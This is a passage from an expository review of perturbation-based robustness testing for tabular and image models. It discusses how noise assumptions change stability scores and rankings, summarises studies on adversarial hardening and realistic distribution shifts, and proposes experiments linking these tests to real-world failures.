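Testers who use simple defaults can accept most of the criticisms so far and still argue that the test, though its score is arbitrary, shows which model is more stable, which is all a team choosing between models needs to know. Critics reply that different assumptions about the features can also change which model ranks as more stable.

The size of the score matters when a model must pass a fixed threshold, and the ranking of models matters when a team must choose one. The ranking of individual predictions matters in other cases, such as when a lender wants a person to check the least stable tenth of its decisions. An assumption can change one of these without changing the others. For example, halving all the noise roughly halves the average movement of any smooth model's predictions but leaves both rankings unchanged.

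### Three models of credit card default

Prakash R and colleagues compared a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network that predict which credit card customers in Taiwan will default. They perturbed each test row 100 times. The table shows how far predictions moved on average when they perturbed only the numerical features, at a 5% budget.

| Noise | Linear model | Boosted trees | Neural network |
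|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, correlated | 0.422 | 0.521 | 0.499 |
| Raw, independent | 0.378 | 0.456 | 0.426 |
| Adaptive, correlated | 0.118 | 0.159 | 0.149 |
| Adaptive, independent | 0.107 | 0.152 | 0.139 |

With correlated noise, switching from raw to adaptive perturbation cuts every score to less than a third. A bank with a limit of 0.2 would reject all three models under raw noise and accept all three under adaptive noise. But the linear model is always the most stable and the boosted trees the least.

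This weakly supports the defenders of simple defaults. Three models have only six possible orders, so two unrelated tests would agree one time in six. The trees also score only 4 to 9% worse than the neural network, and the paper reports one trained version of each model, so retraining them might reverse that order.

### What the scores measure

The scores in the table are more likely to be on the log-odds scale, $\log(p/(1-p))$ for a probability $p$, than on the probability scale given in the paper for yes-or-no outcomes such as default. About 22% of the customers default, and small noise would not move a linear model's predicted probability by an average of 42 percentage points. Prakash R and colleagues also describe the score as having no upper limit, whereas a probability can't change by more than 1. On the log-odds scale, a movement of 0.422 would raise a 20% risk of default to 28% or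 lower it to 14%.

Even on that scale, the scores are too large for 5% noise. Correlated noise of 5% moves a linear score by 5% of that score's standard deviation across customers. A movement of 0.422 would therefore require log-odds with a standard deviation of 8.4, when about 1 would be normal for a model this accurate. The team probably enlarged the noise on whole-number features so that rounding wouldn't remove it. If so, the scores mostly measure the effect of changing a customer's repayment status by a whole step.

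The scale used to measure changes in predictions can also affect the ranking. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a 20% risk to 29%, but a 2% risk only to 3%. A model that makes many predictions near zero therefore scores better when the tester measures changes in probability rather than in log-odds. The trees and the neural network are close enough that this choice could determine which ranks higher.

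### When the order of models changes

The order did change when the Wells Fargo team perturbed the categorical features (sex, education and marital status).

| Features changed | Most stable | Second | Least stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, 5% budget | Linear | Neural network | Trees |
| Categorical | Trees | Linear | Neural network |
| Both, 5% and 20% budgets, raw noise | Linear | Trees | Neural network |
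| Both, larger budgets | Trees | Linear | Neural network |

The first two lines agree on only one of the three pairs of models. The neural network relies more on the categorical features than the other two do, so its performance drops more when those features change.

The same thing can happen with numerical features alone. For a smooth model and small independent noise, the typical movement of a prediction is about

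$$\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2 s_j^2},$$

where $g_j$ is how fast the prediction changes with feature $j$ and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of that feature's noise. Multiplying every $s_j$ by the same number can't change the order of the models. Moving noise from one feature to another can, because models rely on different features. Adaptive perturbation cut the three Taiwan scores by similar factors, so it is not surprising that the order survived.

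Correlation between the noise in different features can also change which of two models is more stable. Suppose one model adds two features, and another subtracts the second from the first and multiplies the result by 1.2. If the noise in both features has equal variance, the first model is more stable when the noises are independent, but the second is more stable when their correlation is above 0.18. A test that used only independent noise would not reveal this reversal.

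Some reversals depend only on the amount of noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), a study of image models, argues for comparing ranks because they don't depend on the overall level of accuracy. It also explains why ranks change with the amount of noise. If accuracy falls in a nearly straight line as noise grows, a model that starts higher but falls faster will eventually drop below the other. For example, once the budget exceeds 4%, a model that starts at 80% accuracy and loses one point for each 1% of budget falls behind one that starts at 78% and loses half a point for each 1%.

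Two noise schemes can therefore disagree at the same stated budget just because one, such as adaptive noise, perturbs the features less. In the Taiwan data, the neural network was more stable than the trees at small numerical budgets, but its output changes grew faster as the budget rose.

The assumed noise distribution affected the final choice of model less than it affected the stability ranking. Prakash R and colleagues preferred the boosted trees, which had the highest AUC on clean data (0.778, against 0.765 for the neural network and 0.745 for the linear model). The trees kept their lead under both raw and adaptive noise, although their AUC fell more sharply than the linear model's. When one model is clearly more accurate, a team may reach the same decision under any reasonable noise distribution. The distribution matters more when the candidates are about equally accurate, which is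 also when teams are most likely to use stability to decide.

### Other comparisons on tables

Few studies apply several noise schemes to the same tabular models. *Towards a framework on tabular synthetic data generation* (2024) compared two boosted-tree models under correlated raw noise, quantile perturbation and noise from a model of the data, averaging the AUC over ten perturbed copies of the test set. Raw noise showed no significant difference between the models, so a team using only that scheme would have judged them equally robust. Under the other two schemes, one model became clearly worse as the noise grew. The raw-noise result may still be right, because the comparison doesn't show that this model would do worse in use.

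*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested several models under eight kinds of perturbation. They included TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions on a new one. Both networks stayed at least as accurate as a tuned boosted-tree model under seven of the perturbations. Under the eighth, the boosted trees lost 11.1 percentage points, and at least one of the networks still fell behind them. The choice of perturbation therefore changes which model wins only if a tester chooses the eighth.

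*TabFSBench* (2025) found less agreement, with no model consistently best across four kinds of feature change and four levels of severity. Khomiakov and Frellsen's comparison of correlated and independent noise can't show whether the ranking of models would change, because their main experiment used a single language model.

General claims about the robustness of a type of model are also risky. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) benchmarked models on simulated sensor failures. Boosted trees had the best average rank on one of its two robustness measures, and on the other they beat every model that had no special training for robustness. Yet boosted trees were the least stable of the three Taiwan models when Gaussian noise changed the numerical features. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and measures differ, but they don't justify calling boosted trees robust in general.

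### The shape of the noise in image tests

Researchers have compared noise distributions more thoroughly on images. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of one network that differed only in their training. The table shows how often, in per cent, a correctly classified image kept its class under noise. The number after each kind of noise is its budget.

| Training | Uniform, 0.12 | Gaussian, 0.12 | Gaussian, 0.10 |
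|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.1 | 30.6 | 44.2 |
| With uniform noise | 70.5 | 49.3 | 67.4 |
| With Laplace noise | 84.4 | 66.4 | 82.1 |
| With Gaussian noise | 85.3 | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| On attacked images | 94.9 | 91.5 | 94.5 |

At a budget of 0.12, the scores differ by up to 21 points between uniform and Gaussian noise but stay in the same order. Lowering the Gaussian budget to 0.10 brings every score to within about 3 points of the uniform one. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the amount of noise, not its shape. Laplace noise gives almost the same scores as Gaussian noise.

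Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, found a similar pattern with four image networks and three datasets. The networks ranked in the same order under Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise, except that two nearly tied networks swapped places on one dataset. The researchers then trained a noise generator for each network to cause as many errors as possible within the same limit. On CIFAR-10 images, ResNet18 was the most robust under all three ordinary distributions, at 95 to 97%. Under the learned noise, it came third with 76.3%, and ResNet50 moved from third to first with 86.8%.

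The size of that lead is doubtful, because the generator didn't always find the worst noise. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues built ResNet50's generator on features from another network, ResNet50's score fell to 80.1%. If we use the lowest score they report for each network, ResNet50 still comes first, but its lead over the runner-up shrinks from 5.5 points to 2.9.

These results support the view that the choice between Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise rarely matters, at least for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a network's response to independent noise adds up many small effects, so the total is close to Gaussian whatever the shape of the individual noises. A table may have only 20 columns, with two or three dominating the prediction, so the shape of the noise can matter more. Pixels also share one unit, so an image test doesn't require deciding how to divide the noise between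 different kinds of feature, the choice that changed the order in the Taiwan data.

### Which predictions are least stable

Prakash R and colleagues also looked for the customers whose predictions moved most. They took the least stable 10% at a 2% budget and compared them with everyone else using the population stability index,

$$\sum_k (n_k-m_k)\log\frac{n_k}{m_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the share of the unstable group in bin $k$ of a feature and $m_k$ the share of the other customers. It is zero if the two groups have the same distribution, and banks commonly treat a value above 0.25 as a large difference. The table gives the index for the boosted trees.

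| Feature | Raw noise | Adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|
| Latest bill | 1.51 | 0.66 |
| Latest repayment status | 0.77 | 1.65 |

Unstable customers stand out mainly by the size of their latest bill under raw noise, but by whether they have been paying on time under adaptive noise. For the linear model, the index for the latest bill falls from 2.01 under raw noise to 0.27 under adaptive noise. The two schemes must have picked some different customers, although the paper doesn't report how many appear in both groups. A lender that checks its least stable decisions by hand would therefore check some different people depending on the scheme, and a developer might try to fix a different feature.

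Scher and Trügler studied how individual predictions rank on two public datasets. They trained a small random forest to tell apart two species of iris from four measurements, and a neural network to classify radar returns in the Ionosphere data from 32 numerical features. On both datasets, distance to the nearest counterexample and flip probability ranked the rows partly differently.

The two measures agreed best at one noise level, which depended on the classifier. The amount of error in a real application depends on the instruments and the people who record the data, so there is no reason to expect it to match that level.

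Not all of this disagreement matters in practice. Rows with flip probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion are both safe, and 10,000 draws will nearly always produce no flips for either. The test therefore can't rank such rows, although the distance does. Disagreement matters more among rows with flip probabilities of several per cent, where it could change which decisions a person reviews.

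### Why random correlations seemed harmless

Scher and Trügler then replaced independent noise with correlated noise, using random covariance matrices with the same total variance. Flip probabilities changed noticeably on Iris but hardly at all on Ionosphere, which has more features. This result alone does not show that dependence matters little when there are many features.

A likely reason for the difference, which they don't give, is that random correlations get weaker as the number of features grows. They made each matrix by filling a square table $A$ with Gaussian numbers and calculating $A^{\top}A$. With $N$ features, a typical correlation in the result is about $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.5 for the four iris features but only 0.18 for the 32 radar features.

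The noise that reaches the decision boundary averages out similarly. For a linear boundary, the relevant quantity is the standard deviation of the noise toward the boundary, which the table compares with its value for independent noise.

| Noise | Standard deviation relative to independent noise |
|---|---|
| Random covariance, 4 features | 0.38 to 1.52 in 95% of matrices |
| Random covariance, 32 features | 0.76 to 1.24 in 95% of matrices |
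| Every pair correlated at 0.5, 32 features with equal weights | 4.1 |

The last line shows the kind of dependence that a shared cause would produce, such as one faulty receiver that affects every reading. Its effect is far outside the range that random matrices produce with 32 features. The agreement on Ionosphere therefore shows that a typical random dependence did little harm there, but it is almost no evidence about the effect of a specific real dependence. The two datasets were also tested with different kinds of model, so the number of features may not be the only reason for the difference.

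### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive study would need many tabular models and several noise schemes, including an error model based on repeated measurements. Blood tests would suit it well because laboratories already have such measurements. Twenty models of similar accuracy would give 190 pairs, and the researchers could count how many pairs have the same robustness ranking under two different schemes.

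A comparison of perturbation schemes that assume different distributions would first have to match the amount of noise. One way is to set each scheme's noise level so that it changes a reference model's predictions by the same average amount. Otherwise, a mild scheme and a severe one could give different verdicts for reasons unrelated to the distribution.

They would also need a baseline, because rankings change somewhat even under a fixed scheme. Each model should be retrained several times with different random starting points and tested again with the same noise. Suppose the rankings under raw noise agree on 90% of model pairs from one retraining to the next. If the rankings under raw noise and the measured error model agree on 88% of pairs, the choice of noise changes little beyond what retraining does, and the defenders of simple defaults are right about rankings. Agreement on only 65%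 would mean that the critics are right and the choice of noise does affect the rankings.

For individual predictions, the researchers could list the least stable tenth of rows under each scheme and check how much the lists overlap. Two unrelated lists would share about 10% of their rows. Retraining the model and repeating the test with the same scheme would again show how much overlap to expect when the scheme doesn't change.

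Finally, the study should change one assumption at a time: the shape of the noise, its division between features, its dependence, and the permitted values. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a company's report on its own tabular model, does something similar by varying only the noise in its artificial datasets and keeping everything else fixed. However, that noise is part of the process that generates the data, whereas a perturbation test adds noise to finished rows. On the evidence so far, the shape of the noise would probably matter least, and its division between features would change the most rankings.

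## Whether realistic tests predict failures in use better

Building a realistic test requires measuring errors, interviewing experts or writing down rules. Supporters think this work is worthwhile because a model's score under likely changes should predict its errors in use. Supporters of crude tests reply that random noise can expose an unstable model in minutes. They can add that a realistic test covers only the disturbances its designers thought of, while noise on every column may reveal a weakness that no expert listed. TabularBench and AURORA show that domain rules change a model's score, but they don't show that the new score predicts errors in use any better.

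### Training on unrealistic changes

If crude and realistic changes expose the same weaknesses, a model trained to withstand the crude ones should also withstand the realistic ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, using seven datasets that covered text classification, traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and malicious software.

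A realistic change had to leave the object usable. For text, the realistic attack swapped words for synonyms, while the unrealistic one replaced single characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". For network traffic, the realistic attack kept related totals consistent. For software, it changed the program itself and checked that the program still ran. The unrealistic attack for both network traffic and software was PGD, a standard worst-case search that follows the model's gradient, and none of the rows it produced satisfied the known rules.

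The table shows the percentage of realistically altered inputs that each model still classified correctly.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic changes | Trained on realistic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet, Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
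| Botnet, Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Malicious software | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

On text, training on crude examples brought only 12 to 31% of the improvement that training on realistic ones did, and 36 to 56% against a second synonym attack. Training on crude examples worked perfectly on the botnet data but hardly at all on malicious software. Using four times as many crude examples made no lasting difference on text or malicious software.

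As with TabularBench's one-class attacks, the perfect botnet scores warrant some caution. Dyrmishi and colleagues altered only botnet traffic, so a network that calls nearly everything a botnet could score perfectly. They measured ordinary performance by AUC, which wouldn't reveal this problem because it depends only on ranking.

The software case also shows that applying a partial list of domain rules can take much more computation without making a model more robust. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried a third attack, MoEvA2, which satisfied every rule they had written for the features. It took 36 seconds per example, against 0.002 for PGD, and training with it left the model at 75.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training. Only examples from real, working programs helped.

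### Why the results differ

Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that crude training works when the two attacks move inputs in similar directions and by similar distances. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.39 for software, 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, and 0.89 and 0.92 for the two text datasets they analysed.

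This separates software from the other two areas, but it doesn't explain why training carried over fully for botnets and only partly for text. Distance doesn't explain it either, because the realistic attack moved rows in the Neris botnet data about four times as far as PGD did, yet crude training gave complete protection. The distances for software are unreliable, since the published table gives MoEvA2 a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 629, which is impossible for a few thousand distances.

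They also observe, more convincingly, that both attacks in the botnet data made their largest change to the same feature, the amount of data sent through one network port. Crude noise would probably give good warning that a credit model relies too heavily on one column, since it changes every column. It is less likely to reveal a weakness that requires several features to change together in a particular way.

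Later work on malicious software supports the view that crude training transfers poorly. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) argue that training should use only changes an attacker could really make, because training on others can weaken a model against real attacks. Their retraining reduced the attack success rate from about 100% to about 0%. However, the test attacks used the same kinds of change as the training, so the result doesn't show whether retraining protects against disturbances nobody listed.

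In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found that detectors trained against feature-space noise remained vulnerable to realistic changes to programs, and vice versa. The two tests would therefore rank the detectors differently by safety. Feature-space noise fooled their undefended detector every time, while realistic changes fooled it 13% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because the feature-space attack had full access to the model, while the realistic attack could only query it.

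All of these studies concern deliberate attacks, and their realistic examples came from attack software instead of real incidents. They show that crude and realistic tests can measure different weaknesses, but not how often either kind of weakness causes a failure in use.

### Realistic changes to gut bacteria data

Accidental changes matter more in medicine. In *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (2026), Perciballi, Fall and colleagues designed perturbations for data on gut bacteria. Each row records each species' share of one patient's sample, so the shares add up to 1. Most entries are zero, either because the species is absent or because the laboratory failed to detect it.

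They used six datasets on cirrhosis, inflammatory bowel disease, obesity and type 2 diabetes, each with 54 to 344 patients and 381 to 572 species. They tested four pretrained networks called tabular foundation models (TabPFN, TabICL, TabDPT and ContextTab). These take labelled patients as examples and predict the diagnosis of new patients without further training. The baselines were a random forest and a boosted-tree model.

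Perciballi and colleagues changed only the new patients' rows and left the example patients unchanged. They first set aside the most informative species, between 1 and 55 per dataset, and then changed the others in three ways. They removed the most abundant of these, turned small values into zeros, or replaced zeros with values drawn from other patients who had that species. After each change, they rescaled the row to add up to 1.

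The flip rate in the table is the share of patients whose predicted class changed. The figures are among the largest for each perturbation, not averages.

| Perturbation | Fall in AUC, percentage points | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing abundant species | 13 (TabDPT, bowel disease) | About 55% (bowel disease) |
| Adding zeros | 12 (ContextTab, obesity) | About 85% (ContextTab, bowel disease) |
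| Filling zeros | 32 (TabDPT, second cirrhosis dataset) | Over 50% (TabDPT, second cirrhosis dataset) |

Removing species was often harmless and sometimes helped. On the data from European women with diabetes, it raised the random forest's AUC by an average of 7.4 points. Filling zeros never helped any model, and it made all six significantly worse on the Chinese diabetes data. Even the boosted trees, the most stable model overall, changed 15 to 25% of their predictions on the bowel disease and Chinese diabetes data.

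Adding zeros changed about 85% of ContextTab's predictions on bowel disease but lowered its AUC by at most 11 points. Most patients' predicted risks probably crossed the threshold in the same direction, which would leave much of their ranking intact. If so, a hospital might undo much of the harm by moving the threshold.

### Why filling zeros did more harm

Perciballi and colleagues think that filling zeros makes new patients look unlike the examples the models rely on. TabDPT looks for similar example patients, and TabICL summarises how each species is distributed among the examples. Filling zeros changes the pattern of absent species across hundreds of columns, whereas removing a species leaves the other zeros in place. Adding zeros improved TabDPT on three datasets, which fits this explanation, but the team didn't test the mechanism separately.

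Another explanation is the size of the changes. Suppose a sample contains 100 of 500 species, each with a 1% share. Filling the other 400 zeros with values of 1% makes the total 500%, so rescaling cuts every original share to 0.2%, including those of the informative species that the test was supposed to protect. If the filled values were 0.001%, which might be more typical of species that a laboratory narrowly missed, the original shares would fall only to 0.996%.

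Perciballi and colleagues concede that undetected species probably lie just above the detection limit, so their filled values may be too large. At the strongest setting, only 1% of the entries were still zero, which made whole rows unrealistic even though each filled value was realistic alone, as if nearly every patient carried nearly every species. Perciballi and colleagues also didn't match the three perturbations for severity, so the results can't show that filling zeros would do the most harm in a hospital.

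The two cirrhosis datasets come from a discovery group of 178 patients and a validation group of 54, and Perciballi and colleagues tested the models within each group separately. They could also have checked their simulations directly by using the discovery group as examples for predicting the validation group, then comparing the real loss with the simulated losses.

### Comparisons with real changes of place or time

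The best direct evidence for using domain knowledge comes from van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues' *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023). They trained models on American cancer patients and tried to forecast the models' accuracy on British ones. They drew values for some features from the British distributions, then filled in the rest with a generative model trained on the American data. This is a distributional perturbation that uses facts about where the model will be used.

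| Basis of the forecast | British data it needs | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American test rows | None | 24.3 |
| American rows resampled to match British features | Some features | 15.9 |
| Differences in the models' confidence | All features, no outcomes | 17.5 |
| Generated rows | Distributions of some features | 2.4 |

These averages cover the seven models with separate results. The paper's own averages differ slightly, perhaps because they include an eighth model. The generated rows also gave the correct ranking of the models, and the forecasts improved as van Breugel and colleagues added more British features.

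This result is impressive, but it comes mainly from one comparison between two countries. A second comparison was between COVID-19 patients in northern and southern Brazil. The ordinary test was also suspiciously bad for random forests and bagged trees, at 33 to 35 points. Such models often fit their training rows almost perfectly, so the same pattern would appear if some of those rows had entered the comparison. The paper describes the rows it used as test data, but this is worth checking.

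Other evidence on tabular data is more limited. According to a poster for *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts*, results on synthetic data correlated strongly with real performance on the electricity and California datasets. The method generates data to match summary statistics of the new setting, so it too uses knowledge of that setting. *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* (2022) evaluated, on ten tabular datasets, methods that learn from synthetic perturbations to predict losses. Methods that rely on measures of shift failed to generalise to unseen domains, while error predictors gave consistent improvements.

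*CAFE* (2026) presents a way to construct new features and tests it under both synthetic shifts and real census shifts, such as from California to Texas. Under the real shifts, its features kept 91 to 95% of the original performance, compared with 82 to 87% for the unmodified features and 49 to 78% for a rival method. CAFE also had the advantage under the synthetic shifts. With only three methods and three real shifts, however, this agreement is weak evidence that synthetic tests predict performance losses under real shifts, and according to the paper, its synthetic shifts miss much of the complexity of real ones.

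Researchers have studied this question more with images. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, report that scores on synthetic corruptions don't always predict robustness to real shifts. They found selections of corruptions that predicted this robustness better than existing benchmarks did.

No published study seems to have correlated a tabular model's score under ordinary feature noise with its later errors at another hospital, in another region or in another year. Nobody has shown that tests based on an error model or a list of domain rules predict those errors better, either. The central claim for realistic tests, that they better predict failures in use, is therefore plausible but little tested.

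### Why feature tests may miss real failures

Any test that changes features and keeps the labels fixed will miss some failures. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that in tables, unlike images, the relationship between features and outcomes often changes, because important variables are missing. If rents rise sharply, applicants with the same recorded income and debt may become worse risks. Their rows look the same as before, so even a model with a flip probability of zero would make more mistakes.

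Errors can also change because the task gets easier or harder. In *TabReD* (2024), which tracked real tabular data over time, errors grew on insurance and housing data as the data shifted, but seemed to fall on a credit dataset. The model could still have done better on the credit data if it had been trained on data from the later period, so a falling error rate doesn't show that the shift did no harm.

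### Fixing the scores before deployment

To test properly whether realistic perturbations predict failures better, researchers would calculate every perturbation score before deployment and compare it with later errors. They could do this with existing records by hiding everything after a chosen date. They would also have to choose the data-cleaning steps, the perturbation budgets and the definition of failure in advance. If they instead tried 20 useless combinations of noise and budget, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one would seem to work could be as high as 64%.

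Hospitals would be a good place to start testing whether realistic tests predict failures better, because models often do worse when they are used at a new hospital. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of studies tested their models on independent data. In studies that reported AUC on both internal and independent data, it was often nearly 0.05 to 0.1 lower on the independent data.

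The study would need many hospitals as well as many patients. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* uses a helpful method, training a model on all hospitals except one, testing it on that one, and repeating this for each hospital. It covered 1,782 patients but only four hospitals. If each hospital contributed one score and one later loss, an observed correlation of 0.5 across four hospitals would have a 95% interval from −0.89 to 0.99. With 30 hospitals, the interval would be 0.17 to 0.73.

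A large collection of shifts can contain far fewer independent tests than its size suggests. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* uses 7,650 real shifts between places, taken from three datasets. That is the total from counting every ordered pair of 51 places in each dataset, so the shifts probably overlap heavily and amount to far fewer than 7,650 independent tests.

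A perturbation score also has to improve on what ordinary accuracy already predicts, since ordinary accuracy takes no extra work to measure. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that ordinary accuracy strongly predicts accuracy after a shift for images and text. *TabFSBench* found a similar relationship on tables when features went missing. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) allows for this by measuring how much better a model does after a shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict, then correlating this figure between synthetic and real shifts. The same calculation would work for tables.

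The researchers should then separate the causes of each loss in performance. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, distinguish losses caused by a change in the mix of patients from losses caused by weaker links between features and outcomes. A feature-perturbation test could reasonably be expected to predict the first kind of loss but not the second. Training a new model on data from the later hospital would show how much of the loss better training data could have avoided.

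If a doctor acts on a warning and prevents a kidney injury, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm. The models should therefore run at first without showing doctors their warnings, so that the predictions don't affect treatment.

Error models should be tested separately, because they describe variation within a patient rather than differences between hospitals. The COVID-19 study simulated this variation, but a hospital could measure it by taking two blood samples from each patient on the same day and counting how many predictions change. It could use the first sample to forecast each patient's chance of a changed prediction, once with raw noise and once with an error model, correcting both forecasts in the same way for the error already in that sample. Among patients with a forecast chance of 10%, about one in ten should get a different prediction from the second sample. If the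 error model did no better than raw noise even in this test, the extra work it requires would be hard to justify.
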